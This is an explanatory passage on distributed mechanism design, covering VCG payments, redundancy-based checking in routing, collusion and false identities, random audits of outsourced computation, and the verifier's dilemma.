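A mechanism can also have several equilibria, and the proof shows only that running the specified program is one of them. Shneidman and Parkes think this matters less for software than for most games, because the designer gives everyone the same default client and some people will run it unaltered. The others then have a reason to expect that equilibrium over any other.

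### Paying everyone the total

The simplest way to stop bidders from understating $V_{N-i}$ is to leave it out of the payments. Under the Groves mechanism, of which VCG is a special case, the centre can pay each participant an amount equal to the others' reported value for the chosen outcome:

$$p_i = -\sum_{j \ne i} v_j(k^*).$$

In the Groves mechanism, each participant's payment includes the value of the allocation to everyone else. This plus the participant's own value is the total value to everyone, so each participant wants the total to be as high as possible. Hiding a good allocation could only lower that total. Parkes and Shneidman use this argument to show that the mechanism has a faithful implementation with any distributed algorithm that finds the best allocation.

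The first bidder gets the item and no money, while the second and third receive 10 each. If the second bidder hid the winning allocation and took the item, it would get only 7. The incentives are right, but the centre collects nothing and pays out 20 to give away an item worth 10.

Tanaka and colleagues show that a designer has little freedom to reduce that deficit. They consider mechanisms that choose the outcome with the lowest total cost and still reach a feasible decision if one participant misbehaves. If each participant's possible cost functions include every quadratic one, such a mechanism is ex post incentive compatible only if it uses Groves payments plus a term that the participant's own actions can't affect. It may also charge more for behaviour that the specified program wouldn't produce for any type. Any charge meant to recover the 20 therefore has to go into that term. VCG uses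 $V_{N-i}$ as that term, which is valid only if $i$ can't influence how the others compute it.

### Keeping bidders out of their own prices

Parkes and Shneidman's partition principle divides the computation so that the centre can find $V_{N-i}$ whatever bidder $i$ does. Bidder $i$ then cannot change the last term of the utility formula, so it maximises its utility by reporting honestly and helping to find the best overall allocation, as it would with Groves payments. The first bidder again pays 7, and there is no deficit.

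One way to do this is with a shared board where the centre posts the best allocation found so far for each problem. Anyone can suggest an improvement, and the centre checks it before posting it. The first bidder can keep quiet about the allocation worth 7, but once it is posted, the bidder can't remove it or replace it with a worse one. The first bidder also can't end the search for $V_{N-1}$ early, because that search stops only when every other bidder says that it is finished.

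Another way is to have each bidder look only for allocations that give it something, and to have the centre ignore any others it sends. To find $V_{N-1}$, the second and third bidders each submit the allocation in which they get the item, worth 7 and 4 respectively, and the centre takes the larger value. The first bidder has no allocation to submit for this problem, so it cannot withhold one. The bidders must not build on one another's intermediate results, because the first bidder could then spoil a calculation that the others rely on.

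Both versions require solving the problem again without each bidder in turn, so an auction with 100 participants requires solving 101 problems instead of one. *M-DPOP* (Petcu, Faltings and Parkes, 2008) reduces this computation by reusing parts of the main calculation that the absent participant could not have influenced. The algorithm is for decisions such as scheduling meetings across many organisations, where each participant exchanges messages with those who share an interest in the same decision. The only central authority is a bank that collects payments. In meeting-scheduling experiments, reuse avoided as much as 87% of the computation for the extra problems. The saving depends on how closely the decisions are connected, and ranged from almost 100% for very sparse problems to about 20% for highly connected ones.

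The participants lose whatever the bank collects, and in some of the problems that Petcu and colleagues studied this loss came to 35% of the total value of the solution. Simply handing the money back would break faithfulness. In the auction, splitting the 7 equally would give each bidder a refund of about 2.33. The second bidder could then raise its bid to 9, which would raise the price to 9 and its own refund to 3. A safe refund, like every other part of the payment, must not depend on what its recipient does. *BB-M-DPOP* looks for structure in the decisions that would let the bank keep less.

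### Asking only about types

The partition principle lets participants do any amount of computation for the mechanism, whereas under the information-revelation principle they only answer questions about their own preferences. Parkes and Shneidman show that a mechanism of this second kind is a faithful implementation if the rule it carries out is strategyproof and each participant's answers must be consistent. The proof needs only the last inequality of the earlier argument. Because participants relay no messages and share no calculations, an altered client can only behave like the specified program with a different type.

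In an ascending auction, the price rises, and the specified program stays in while the price is no higher than the bidder's value. If three bidders have values of 10, 7 and 4, the third drops out at 4 and the second at 7, and the first wins at a price of 7. The centre never learns that the first bidder would have paid 10. A program modified to drop out at 5 would have the same effect as the specified program run by a bidder with a value of 5. To keep answers consistent, the auction has to stop bidders from retracting bids or jumping ahead of the current price, because the specified program does neither.

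The same idea works for some methods of solving large planning problems. In Dantzig-Wolfe decomposition, a centre announces prices for shared resources, each unit of a firm replies with the allocation it would prefer at those prices, and the centre uses the replies to revise the prices. Each reply may require a lot of local calculation, but it reveals only the unit's preferences. The centre repeats the process, leaving out one unit at a time, to calculate the VCG payments.

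Those payments are essential because a participant can gain by departing from the algorithm if everyone is charged the final price. Tanaka and colleagues show this with two participants who share one unit of a resource. A participant who gets $z$ has a cost of $(z-1)^2$, so each would like the whole unit. If both follow the algorithm, each gets 1/2 at a price of 1 and has a total cost of 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4. If the first always asks for 1/3 instead, the price falls to 2/3 and its total cost falls to 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3. It accepts a smaller share because asking for less lowers the price of everything it buys.

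The VCG payment charges a participant for the cost its share imposes on the other. With equal shares, that payment is 1/4, which makes the participant's total cost 1/2. Asking for 1/3 would now raise the total to 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9, so the participant no longer gains by doing so. When there are many participants and none of them can move the price much, the two ways of charging give nearly the same payments, so the simpler price is probably good enough.

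### When the algorithm only gets close

Many engineering algorithms approach the optimum step by step without reaching it exactly. The Groves argument depends on the exact optimum, so a participant might gain a little by steering the remaining error in its favour. Tanaka and colleagues therefore define asymptotic incentive compatibility: for any $\epsilon > 0$, running the algorithm for enough rounds ensures that nobody can gain more than $\epsilon$ by deviating. The leader picks an $\epsilon$ too small to be worth deviating for and works out how many rounds that requires.

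One example is a group of robots that have to meet at the average of their starting positions. Each robot repeatedly adjusts its position using information from its neighbours. A robot could save fuel by standing still and letting the others come to it. Under the proposed taxes, each robot pays according to the others' costs, and if the group fails to converge as fast as the algorithm should, every robot pays a large penalty. The leader only announces the rules at the beginning and calculates the taxes at the end.

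The collective penalty makes standing still unattractive if the other robots follow the protocol, as the ex post condition assumes. If one of them breaks down, the obedient ones are still penalized. Tanaka and colleagues also limit their claim to problems where more rounds reliably bring the answer closer with reasonable effort. For computationally hard problems such as large combinatorial auctions, getting close enough to the answer could take far too long, and other researchers had already shown that a crude approximation to Groves payments need not give even approximately correct incentives.

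### Relays, side deals and idle bidders

Parkes and Shneidman assume that every participant can report to the centre over a trusted channel. Without one, the second bidder could relay the first bidder's report, change 10 to 1,000, and collect a Groves payment of 1,000 from the centre. Tanaka and colleagues similarly have to assume that participants can't "hack the rule of the game" by interfering with the announcement of the algorithm or the calculation of taxes, or quit before the taxes fall due. Someone also has to enforce the result. In the routing scheme, the networks themselves must send traffic along the chosen routes and pay what they owe, so the proof has to cover those actions too.

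The proofs consider one deviating participant at a time, which leaves out collusion. Under the partition principle, the second bidder is responsible for finding the allocation worth 7. If it does not report that allocation, the first bidder's price falls to 4. The second bidder would not have won anyway, so the first could give it 1 of the 3 saved and both would be better off. Shneidman also excludes participants who pose as several people, and those who learn from one round of a repeated game how to play the next. The second exclusion matters for routing because routing goes on indefinitely. He notes that, according to Afergan, the equilibrium in the scheme of Feigenbaum and colleagues does not hold when the game is repeated.

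Even without a bribe, the second and third bidders have no reason to look for the allocation worth 7. It determines the price that the first bidder pays to the centre, and they get none of the money. The partition principle prevents the first bidder from sabotaging the search, but it relies on the other two, who are indifferent, to carry it out. If they skipped it, the first bidder would get the item for nothing without altering any software. Parkes and Shneidman acknowledge the tension in assuming that computation takes enough effort to be worth sharing, yet so little that people will do it for no reward.

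Participants may also care what others pay. A firm bidding against the same rival every week, for example, might well care how much the rival spends. *A Truthful Mechanism Design for Distributed Optimisation Algorithms in Networks* (2025) criticises earlier work for treating participants as "strategic and friendly" and neglecting manipulations that change only what others pay. Its own mechanism is for gradient-based distributed algorithms, which improve a solution by moving in the direction that lowers cost.

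One remedy is to pay bidders to search for better allocations. Parkes and Shneidman cite an auction designed by Brewer, in which anyone who finds a better allocation receives a share of the extra revenue. This persuaded human bidders to search in an experiment, though Brewer gave no formal equilibrium analysis. Penalties can also work. Shneidman calls an implementation strongly faithful if every deviation makes the participant strictly worse off, so it does not rely on indifferent participants to comply. Parkes and Shneidman's redundancy principle aims to achieve this by giving the same calculation to at least two participants and punishing wrong answers.

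## Repeating the work on several machines and comparing the answers

The redundancy principle gives bidders a reason to do calculations that they would do only out of goodwill under the partition principle. Parkes and Shneidman prove that the redundancy principle works for any strategyproof rule whose computation can be split into steps. A designer can even ask the first bidder to help calculate its own price.

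### How the redundancy principle works

The procedure has four steps:

1. Participants report their types to the centre.
2. The designer divides the computation into separate pieces.
3. The centre gives each piece, with the inputs it needs, to two or more participants.
4. If their answers match, the centre accepts them. If not, it repeats the calculation itself and punishes whoever was wrong, either with a fine or by excluding them for a while.

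In the auction with values of 10, 7 and 4, the centre might ask the first and third bidders to find $V_{N-1}$. Suppose the first bidder's altered client reports 4 and the third bidder reports 7. The centre sees the mismatch, finds that the answer is 7, and fines the first bidder. The first bidder pays this fine on top of the 7 it would have paid for the item anyway.

The pieces can be much smaller than this. In a large auction for combinations of items, the centre could lay out the possible allocations as a tree and ask two bidders to search below the same branch for 20 steps. The centre also needs less computation to repeat a small piece.

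To prove that this is a faithful implementation, take participant $i$ and assume that everyone else runs the specified program. Whatever type $i$ has reported, its partner's answer is correct, so a wrong answer from $i$ causes a mismatch and a penalty. By assumption, the penalty exceeds anything $i$ could gain from the wrong answer, so $i$ computes correctly. Its only remaining choice is which type to report, and because the rule is strategyproof, it does best to report the true one.

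A similar argument deals with laziness, although Parkes and Shneidman leave the cost of computing out of their model. Let $c$ be the cost of doing the calculation, $F$ the fine and $q$ the chance that a guess is right. Guessing saves $c$ but costs $(1-q)F$ on average, so a participant does the work if

$$(1-q)F > c.$$

If "no better allocation exists" is the right answer nine times out of ten, the fine has to be more than ten times the cost of the calculation.

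The participants do every computation twice, so an auction with 100 bidders requires 202 solutions instead of 101. If they all follow the rules, the centre never has to compute anything. It still needs enough computing power to settle a dispute, because otherwise it couldn't enforce the fine.

### Threats and matching wrong answers

Punishing both participants whenever they disagree would let one threaten the other, although it would spare the centre from computing anything. The first bidder could announce that it will report 4 no matter what. The third bidder would then pay a fine if it reported 7 but not if it reported 4. Since it doesn't care what the first bidder pays for the item, it would report 4. When the centre recomputes the answer and fines only the bidder who was wrong, the third bidder can ignore the threat and report 7.

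Recomputing after a mismatch doesn't help when both answers are wrong in the same way. If each bidder expects the other to report 4, neither gains by switching to 7. If the computation takes a lot of resources, both may prefer to skip it and report that they found nothing better. Parkes and Shneidman suggest that the centre could also recheck a small random share of matching answers. Otherwise they rely on the default client to steer people towards the honest equilibrium. This is less reassuring once altered clients are circulating, because two strangers who download the same work-skipping client will return the same wrong answer without colluding.

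### The routing mechanism and who computes the bill

Internet routing is a harder case because there is no centre to repeat a disputed calculation. In the scheme of Feigenbaum and colleagues, payments follow the VCG rule. If $c_k$ is the declared cost of network $k$, $D$ is the cost of the cheapest route and $D_{-k}$ is the cost of the cheapest route that avoids $k$, the sender pays $k$

$$p_k = c_k + (D_{-k} - D)$$

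per packet. For the route through networks with costs of 2 and 1, where the alternative costs 5, this gives the payments of 4 and 3 from before. Feigenbaum and colleagues prove that no other strategyproof scheme pays nothing to networks that carry no transit traffic. They also assume that the network is biconnected, meaning that it stays connected if any one member drops out. Otherwise $D_{-k}$ might not exist, and $k$ could charge a monopoly price.

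A network can't get paid more by computing incorrectly, because the other networks ignore its messages when they calculate what they owe it. The problem is that each sender calculates how much it owes.

*Using Redundancy to Improve Robustness of Distributed Mechanism Implementations* (Shneidman and Parkes, 2003) was an early attempt to fix this. It distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. Redundant communication sends copies of a message along separate paths, so that a relay can't change one copy unnoticed. Redundant computation has other participants repeat a calculation so that a third party can compare the results. Unlike the signed messages that Feigenbaum and colleagues had suggested, redundant computation can catch cheating without anyone having to suspect it first. The difficulty is choosing the checkers and getting them the information they need without too much extra traffic.

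### Neighbours as checkers

Shneidman developed a full version, called FPSS+ after the initials of the four designers of the original scheme. Neighbouring networks all check one another. The network being checked, called the principal, forwards each routing or pricing update it receives to its checkers, which repeat its calculations. A trusted referee then collects a hash of each result, a short fingerprint that is practically never the same for two different tables. The referee only compares the hashes, so it doesn't need to know how to compute a route or a price.

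The calculation has three phases, and the referee must certify each before the next begins:

- **Costs.** Networks announce their own costs and pass on everyone else's. All of them should end up with the same list. In a biconnected network, a relay that changes another network's cost can't stop the true figure from arriving by a different path.
- **Routes.** Each network works out its cheapest routes, and its neighbours check them against the list of costs. A false route deprives some network of transit income, and that network is a neighbour of one that adopted the false route, so it has both the means and a reason to object.
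- **Prices.** Each network works out what it owes the others. Every entry in its table carries a tag naming the neighbour whose message last changed it.

If the fingerprints don't match, the referee restarts the phase. There is no fine at this point, but no traffic flows until all three phases are complete, and Shneidman assumes that networks want to be connected more than they want to save money.

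### One altered message

Suppose a principal P has three neighbours, C1, C2 and C3. C1 sends P a message from which P should calculate that it owes a transit network 4 per packet. P would prefer to owe 2, so its altered client changes the message before forwarding it to C2 and C3.

C2 and C3 now calculate a price of 2. C1 calculates 4, because it wrote the original message. If P reports the fingerprint of a table with 2, it won't match C1's, and if P reports one for a table with 4, it won't match C2's and C3's. Either way, the referee finds a mismatch and restarts the pricing phase. P can get all four fingerprints to match only by forwarding the message unaltered and calculating 4.

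P might instead invent a message and claim that C2 sent it. But C2 never sent that message, so its table would differ from the others. Checkers also ignore any entry tagged with the name of a network that isn't P's neighbour.

A checker could be tempted to let an error pass if P's false table overpaid that checker and underpaid everyone else. To catch this, Shneidman relies on a symmetry in the prices. P owes a transit network the same amount for traffic to a distant network as the distant network owes that transit network for traffic to P, so P's false figure would not match the distant network's figure.

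FPSS+ protects only the calculation. An extension, FPSS++, covers what happens once traffic flows. Checkers count the packets that enter and leave each network and keep their own record of what it owes. A network that relabels its own packets as somebody else's, to avoid paying for them, will appear to send out more transit packets than came in. The fine for under-reporting a bill is slightly more than the amount concealed. FPSS++ doesn't stop a network from changing the contents of a packet, though Shneidman sees no financial reason for a network to do this.

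### What the checking costs

Shneidman simulated the schemes on a map of the Internet from May 2002, using a biconnected part of it with about 8,900 networks. The simulation measured how much message traffic each network received while the routes and prices were being set up, in megabytes:

| Network | Original scheme | With checkers | With checkers and at most 100 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least traffic | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
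| Median | 2.0 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| 95th percentile | 2.1 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| Most traffic | 48.6 | 4,949.5 | 189.3 |

Checking therefore multiplied the traffic by a factor of 2 to about 100, depending on the network, but did not change the number of rounds of messages needed to reach stable prices.

The number of neighbours matters because a network has to receive and process a copy of nearly everything its neighbours receive. This was manageable for the 94% of networks that had ten neighbours or fewer. But the best-connected network had 2,615, so it had to repeat the calculations of more than a quarter of the other networks.

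Using fewer checkers would break the proof. If C1 were not a checker in the example above, P could alter C1's message and none of the remaining checkers would have the original. Shneidman instead removed links until no network had more than 100 neighbours, which affected only the most connected 0.3%. This cut the increase to between 2 and roughly 10 times. Some routes became longer, mostly by one extra transit network. Networks might well limit their own links if each new neighbour meant more checking, so the mechanism could change the structure of the network it runs on.

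These figures measure only the overhead of checking. Nobody cheated in the simulation and no machine failed, and Shneidman had to invent the transit costs, which he set equal for every network. Only the proof supports the claim that participants can't gain by cheating.

The proof assumes that costs and links never change, that every network has a secure channel to a referee everyone trusts, and that no two networks collude. Shneidman says that neither the original scheme nor his extension could run on a live network under these limits. The original scheme also ignores that many real networks choose routes for business reasons and carry transit traffic only for their customers.

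Restarting also punishes everyone with a delay, because the referee can tell that two tables differ but not who is to blame. One network with a broken memory chip could keep the whole system from ever starting. Shneidman and Parkes acknowledged in the earlier work that a single irrational or faulty participant could waste everyone's effort, and that practical systems would need better-targeted penalties.

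### What neighbours can detect without repeating the work

Participants can catch some cheating just from the messages they would receive anyway. *Designing Local Distributed Mechanisms* (Hirvonen and Ranjbaran, 2026) studies problems in which each participant deals only with its neighbours. A deviation is called detectable if a single participant can prove it from the messages it has received. The paper assumes that anyone who reports a detectable deviation earns enough to make reporting worthwhile, that the penalty always outweighs the gain from cheating, and that nobody can forge evidence. Each participant's outcome and payment are also visible to all its neighbours. The designer then has to worry only about lies that no single neighbour can prove, such as quoting different bids to different neighbours.

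Their mechanism covers cases where neighbours can't act at the same time. Suppose three radio transmitters stand in a line, each interferes with its neighbours, and their owners value transmitting at 10, 7 and 4. The mechanism repeatedly selects any transmitter that outbids all its remaining neighbours, then rules those neighbours out. The first transmitter beats the second, which leaves the third free to transmit. Each winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. The first pays 7, because the second would have beaten any lower bid, and the third pays nothing.

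If the second owner bids 11, it wins but has to pay 10 for something it values at 7. The second owner can't claim to owe less, because the first owner knows that a bid below 10 would have lost. To break ties, neighbours simultaneously exchange random strings and combine them by exclusive-or, so neither controls the result. When no transmitter has more than $\Delta$ neighbours, the winners' total value is at least $1/\Delta$ of the best possible total.

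Hirvonen and Ranjbaran also show that many other mechanisms can't work in this setting when a participant is the only link between its neighbours and the result depends on what it tells them about the rest of the network. Suppose the mechanism ranks transmitters by bid divided by number of neighbours. A transmitter that bids 12 and has four neighbours should score 3, but it could tell each neighbour that it has no others and score 12. The neighbours can't check this because they can communicate only through the liar. VCG has the same weakness, because a participant can lie about how much its presence costs people further away. This is a worst-case result, since the liar may have to guess what its neighbours will reveal. It also doesn't contradict the proof for FPSS+, because a biconnected network has no participant that is the only link between its neighbours.

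### When the checkers collude or have the same owner

All of these schemes work by detecting disagreement, so they fail when participants who should disagree have a reason to agree. In the auction, the first bidder could pay the third to report 4 as well, much as it could pay the second to keep quiet under the partition principle.

Although every neighbour is a checker in FPSS+, P doesn't have to bribe them all, because only C1 can contradict the altered message. If C1 agrees to use the altered version too, all four fingerprints match, and only the price at the far end of the route could reveal the collusion.

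A participant with several identities doesn't need to bribe anyone. Suppose a system has 100 identities, one person secretly controls 10 of them, and the centre picks two at random for each task. The chance that both belong to that person is

$$\frac{10}{100} \times \frac{9}{99} \approx 0.9\%.$$

Over 100 tasks, the chance that the person gets both copies of at least one is about 60%. If identities are free and the person creates 90 more, the chance of getting both copies of any given task rises to about 28%. Giving each task to three identities instead of two would only lower the chance of getting every copy to about 14%.

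False identities can also defeat VCG, even when every calculation is correct. Suppose a group is choosing between two meeting dates. One member values Monday at 10, and the rest together value Tuesday at 7. Monday wins, and that member pays 7 for having changed the result. If the same person takes part under two names and reports 10 under each, Monday would still win if either name were removed. Neither name alone changes the result, so the person pays nothing. Checkers who repeat the arithmetic would find nothing wrong, because only the list of participants is false.

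Shneidman points out that no rule for choosing the most valuable option can make honesty a dominant strategy and also withstand collusion, even if the size of the colluding group is limited. A condition such as coalition-proof equilibrium, which considers groups that deviate together, is therefore hard to meet. In his system for group decisions, he used an anonymity service to hide participants from one another and restricted them to fixed message formats. These measures make it harder for strangers to collude, but they don't stop friends who can phone each other or one person with two machines.

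### Paying colluders to betray each other

A designer who can't prevent people from agreeing to cheat can try to make them break the agreement. Shneidman's system gives participants who see somebody else cheat a reason to report it, even if they have agreed to keep quiet. Suppose two participants hold proof of the cheating, and each could gain at most 20 if both keep quiet. If only one reports it, that participant receives 21 and the silent one loses 21. If both report it, each receives 1. Whatever the other does, each does better by reporting, so the referee pays out only 2 in total.

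*Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (Dong, 2017) applies a similar idea to cloud computing. A customer who sends a calculation to a cloud company wants to know that the answer is right, but cryptographic proofs of correctness were so expensive that computing in-house would have been cheaper. Dong has the customer give the same task to two clouds and discourage them from colluding by using smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and pay out money automatically, to set them against each other. If the clouds don't collude, comparing their answers is enough. The customer pays for the work twice, plus a small transaction fee. Dong proves that the contracts work under certain assumptions and shows that they are feasible by running them on the Ethereum network.

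In a simplified contract with invented figures, each cloud receives 10 for a task that costs it 6, and puts down a deposit of 20. If the answers differ, an arbiter repeats the calculation, and a cloud that was wrong loses its fee and gives its deposit to the one that was right.

| | Other cloud computes | Other cloud submits the agreed false answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Compute** | 4 | 24 |
| **Submit the agreed false answer** | −20 | 10 |

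If the clouds agree to submit the same false answer, each makes 10, compared with 4 for honest work. But if one cloud submits the false answer, the other can make 24 by computing the right one. Each cloud does better by computing whatever the other does, so neither can trust the other to keep to the deal.

The clouds could respond with their own contract. Suppose each posts a bond of 30, which goes to its partner if it breaks the deal. Betrayal now yields 24 − 30 = −6, so cheating together is worthwhile again. The customer could restore the temptation to betray by raising the deposit above 36, but the clouds could then raise their bond. The customer might do better to reward a cloud for confessing in secret while submitting the agreed false answer. The two answers would still match, so the clouds' contract would not take the bond. A cloud that knows its partner can do this has less reason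 to join the deal.

None of this works if both clouds belong to the same owner. That owner makes 20 by submitting two false answers and 8 by doing the work twice. If one of its clouds betrays the other, it makes 24 − 20 = 4, because the deposit only moves between its own accounts. The customer therefore has to know who owns each machine. A customer can be fairly confident that two large rival companies have different owners, but not that two anonymous machines on an open network do.

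## Random audits, fines and the incentive to skip checking

A customer who can't tell which machines share an owner can instead hire a single worker and redo some of the jobs itself. How many it must redo depends on how much the worker would save by skipping the work. Most of the proofs so far omit that saving because they treat computation as free.

### When computation has a price

Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, built a version of game theory in which players pay for computation, so a designer can no longer count on indifferent participants to do the work, as Parkes and Shneidman do. Each player chooses a program, and every program has a complexity on every input. This is a number that can stand for running time, memory use or the length of the code. A player's utility depends on everyone's types, on the actions their programs take and on these complexities. The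 programs $M_1, \dots, M_n$ are in equilibrium when

$$U_i(M_i, M_{-i}) \;\ge\; U_i(M_i', M_{-i})$$

for every player $i$ and every alternative program $M_i'$, where $U_i$ is $i$'s average utility after computing costs.

Under the earlier conditions, an altered client could beat the specified program only by changing the outcome. Here it can beat it by reaching the same outcome with less work, so the losing bidders who were indifferent to searching for the first bidder's price now do better with a client that skips the search.

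Halpern and Pass imagine giving a player a large odd number and asking whether it is prime. A right answer earns $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and declining to answer earns $1. If computation is free, the player should always work out the answer. But if the number is so long that working it out costs more than the extra dollar a right answer earns, the player should decline.

Some other familiar results also fail. In standard rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random. If running a program that randomises lowers a player's payoff more than running one that always plays rock, each player prefers a simple program that beats the other's most likely move, and no equilibrium exists.

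Mechanism designers are more likely to care that the revelation principle can fail when payoffs depend on how many bits a player sends. The principle is, roughly, that anything a mechanism can achieve in equilibrium can also be achieved by asking participants to report their types truthfully. Suppose two players each hold a long string of bits, and the strings are either identical or agree in at most $k$ places. Each player earns 1 for saying correctly whether the strings are identical, but only if it has sent fewer than $k+2$ bits. Both can earn 1 by sending their first $k+1$ bits to a trusted mediator, because the strings are identical if those bits match and different if they don't. A player that reported its whole string would send too many bits and earn nothing, so full and truthful reports are not an equilibrium with any mediator.

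The effort of switching programs can also work in the designer's favour. A participant can download the specified program for free, but any other program takes effort to write. If that effort outweighs the small amount anyone could gain by deviating, the specified programs are an exact equilibrium. But Kazaa's history suggests that this protection lasts only until somebody publishes an altered client. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that one could explain almost any behaviour by assuming that switching takes enough effort. They reply that people do stay with strategies they know aren't the best, because changing is a bother.

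### How often to audit

Suppose a customer pays $r$ for a job that costs the worker $c$ to do properly. After receiving the answer, the customer redoes the job with probability $a$. If it finds that the worker skipped the job, the worker loses $r$ and pays a fine $F$. An honest worker makes $r - c$. A cheat who does no work makes $(1-a)r - aF$ on average. Honesty is at least as profitable when

$$a \;\ge\; \frac{c}{r+F}.$$

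With $r = 10$ and $c = 6$, the customer has to audit 10% of jobs if the fine is 50 and 60% if there is no fine. If redoing a job also costs the customer 6, audits cost it 0.6 per job with the fine and 3.6 without.

The worker must not be able to predict which jobs the customer will audit. The customer also can't rely on a huge fine and hardly any audits, even though that seems best under the formula. Workers can't lose more than they have, and an anonymous worker can abandon its account and come back under a new name. The customer can count only on money it already holds, so it asks for a deposit.

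Locking up a deposit costs the worker something as well. Suppose it costs 1% of the deposit per job. If the fine equals the deposit, audits and deposit together cost

$$\frac{36}{10+F} + 0.01F$$

per job. The total is lowest at a deposit of 50, where audits cost 0.6 and the deposit 0.5. With no deposit it is 3.6, and with a deposit of 200 it is about 2.2.

### Honest mistakes and lucky guesses

Honest workers sometimes return wrong answers, perhaps because of a faulty memory chip or because two machines round numbers differently. If an audit wrongly condemns an honest answer with probability $e$, the condition becomes

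$$a \;\ge\; \frac{c}{(1-e)(r+F)}.$$

For $e = 5\%$ and a fine of 50, the audit rate only needs to rise from 10% to about 10.5%. Large fines are a bigger problem. If the customer audits 10% of jobs and raises the fine to 1,000 as a precaution, an honest worker expects to lose 0.1 × 0.05 × 1,010 = 5.05 per job through mistaken penalties. That is more than its profit of 4, so it won't take the job.

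Lucky guesses weaken audits just as they weaken the comparison of duplicate answers. If a free guess is right with probability $q$, the condition is

$$a \;\ge\; \frac{c}{(1-q)(r+F)}.$$

For the same job, the customer needs these audit rates:

| Chance that a guess is right | No fine | Fine of 50 | Fine of 590 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | Impossible | 20% | 2% |
| 90% | Impossible | 100% | 10% |

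Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues studied this problem in *Incentivizing Outsourced Computation* (2008) because they wanted a bank to be able to outsource the checking of electronic coins. Nearly all coins are valid, so a lazy contractor could answer "valid" every time and rarely be wrong. Belenkiy and colleagues add that a contractor asked whether radio-telescope data contains signs of alien life could, similarly, answer "no" safely.

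Their remedy is to have the contractor return, along with the answer, a hash of all its intermediate results, which it can't guess. This works if there is no shortcut to those results, so that a program doing half the work on average gets the right hash only about half the time. Then $q$ is practically zero, and the customer in the table can use the first row again. The job has to be deterministic, and if the program uses random numbers, the customer must supply the seed. An honest contractor that reaches the right answer with a faster algorithm would also fail the check, because the check covers the algorithm as well as the answer.

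Belenkiy and colleagues don't assume that the customer knows $c$, which differs between contractors and changes with how busy they are. They instead make cheating unprofitable even for someone whose time is worth nothing. For answers that can't be guessed, this requires

$$a \;\ge\; \frac{r}{r+F},$$

or about 17% in the example with a fine of 50. The extra audits are useful against vandals. At an audit rate of 10%, somebody who submits nothing but junk still makes 4 per job on average, as much as an honest worker. At 17% the vandal makes nothing.

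Higher fines limit vandals further if the customer hires only contractors whose balance covers the fine. A vandal must then do some jobs properly to pay the fines on the others. With 10% audits and a fine of 190, it can return wrong answers for at most half its jobs before it runs out of money. Requiring this balance also makes it harder for honest newcomers to get started.

Companies that sell access to AI models have a similar opportunity to cut corners. They can save money by answering some requests with a smaller model or a compressed copy instead of the large model the buyer paid for. This is hard to detect because the cheaper model will often give an equally good reply, and buyers often can't run the advertised model themselves to compare. A model that picks its words partly at random can also answer the same question differently each time, so one odd reply is weak evidence of substitution.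 Suppose the advertised model gets 90% of some test questions right and the cheaper one 85%. To catch complete substitution 90% of the time while wrongly accusing an honest seller 5% of the time, an auditor needs about 360 questions. If the seller uses the cheaper model for only one request in five, the auditor needs about 8,000 questions for the same reliability. The questions also have to look like ordinary requests, or the seller can use the advertised model for the test and the cheaper one for everything else.

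### When the customer might cheat

Belenkiy and colleagues trust the customer to pay what it owes and to fine only cheats, but Eisele, Eghtesad and colleagues trust neither side in *Mechanisms for Outsourcing Computation via a Decentralized Market* (2020). Their system, MODiCuM, lets owners of idle devices sell computing time to strangers. Buyer and seller each place a deposit in a smart contract. If the buyer rejects a result, a mediator that both have agreed to trust reruns the job, and the party at fault forfeits its deposit.

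A dishonest buyer could submit a program that randomly flips the sign of its answer. The buyer knows to ignore the sign and can still use the result, but can claim that the seller's answer is wrong whenever the sign is unusual. The mediator therefore runs a disputed job several times and blames the buyer if the results differ. Sellers must also run jobs in isolation, because otherwise a program could detect whose machine it was on and behave differently for the mediator.

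Eisele and colleagues prove that if the buyer never checks, the seller's best response is always to cheat. They set the penalty at 50 times the job's estimated price and have the mediator run disputed jobs twice, at the loser's expense. The buyer then has to check only about 2% of results. The audit condition gives nearly the same figure. In the worst case, a cheating seller saves almost the whole price $r$ and, if caught, loses $r$ plus $52r$ for the penalty and the two reruns, so the required rate is about 1/53.

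That low rate depends on a deposit of more than 50 times the price of the job. The buyer also paid about $0.17 per job in transaction fees at Ethereum prices at the time, as much as Amazon charged for about six hours of computing on a comparable machine, so the system made sense only for very long jobs. The mediator also has to be honest, because one that colludes with the buyer can take a seller's deposit once before that seller stops trusting it. Eisele and colleagues expect mediators to protect their reputations, but they left the proof for later.

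### The verifier's dilemma

The audit condition assumes that the customer will keep auditing at the rate it promised. Suppose a customer has promised to audit 10% of jobs, and its workers are honest as a result. The customer then spends 0.6 per job confirming correct answers. It could save that money by secretly stopping the audits, but a worker who suspects it has done so has no reason to stay honest.

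This is the verifier's dilemma, which Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *One Node, Two Roles*, trace to a 2015 paper by Luu and colleagues. In a simple version, a checker pays $k$ to check an answer and earns a bounty $B$ if it finds cheating. If workers cheat on a fraction $x$ of jobs, a check earns $xB - k$ on average. Checking pays only if

$$x \;\ge\; \frac{k}{B}.$$

With $k = 1$ and $B = 100$, checkers stop checking as soon as the cheating rate falls below 1%. Cheating is then profitable again, so the rate can't settle at zero. In equilibrium, workers cheat on 1% of jobs, and checkers check just often enough to make workers indifferent between cheating and working honestly. If the worker's figures are as before and the fine is 110, checkers check 5% of jobs, so nearly all the cheating goes unnoticed.

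Raising the fine doesn't reduce cheating in this model. With a fine of 230, checkers need to check only 2.5% of jobs to keep the workers indifferent, and the cheating rate stays at 1%. To lower that rate, the designer has to raise the bounty or make checking cheaper. A bounty of 1,000 would bring it down to 0.1%. But the bounty has to be smaller than the fine, or a worker could cheat on purpose and collect the bounty by reporting itself under another name. So a larger fine is useful mainly because it allows a larger bounty.

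### Bitcoin miners who skipped validation

In July 2015, Bitcoin miners lost money because many of them had stopped checking one another's work. Miners compete to add the next block of transactions to a shared ledger, and each new block builds on the one before. A miner earns its reward only if the rest of the network accepts its block, so it is supposed to check the previous block before building on it.

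Peter Todd explained in the bitcoin-dev mailing list thread *Fork of invalid blocks due to BIP66 violations* (2015) that miners often receive a block's header (a short summary) seconds or tens of seconds before they can get the whole block and check it fully. A miner that starts work from the header without checking the block gains that time over miners that wait.
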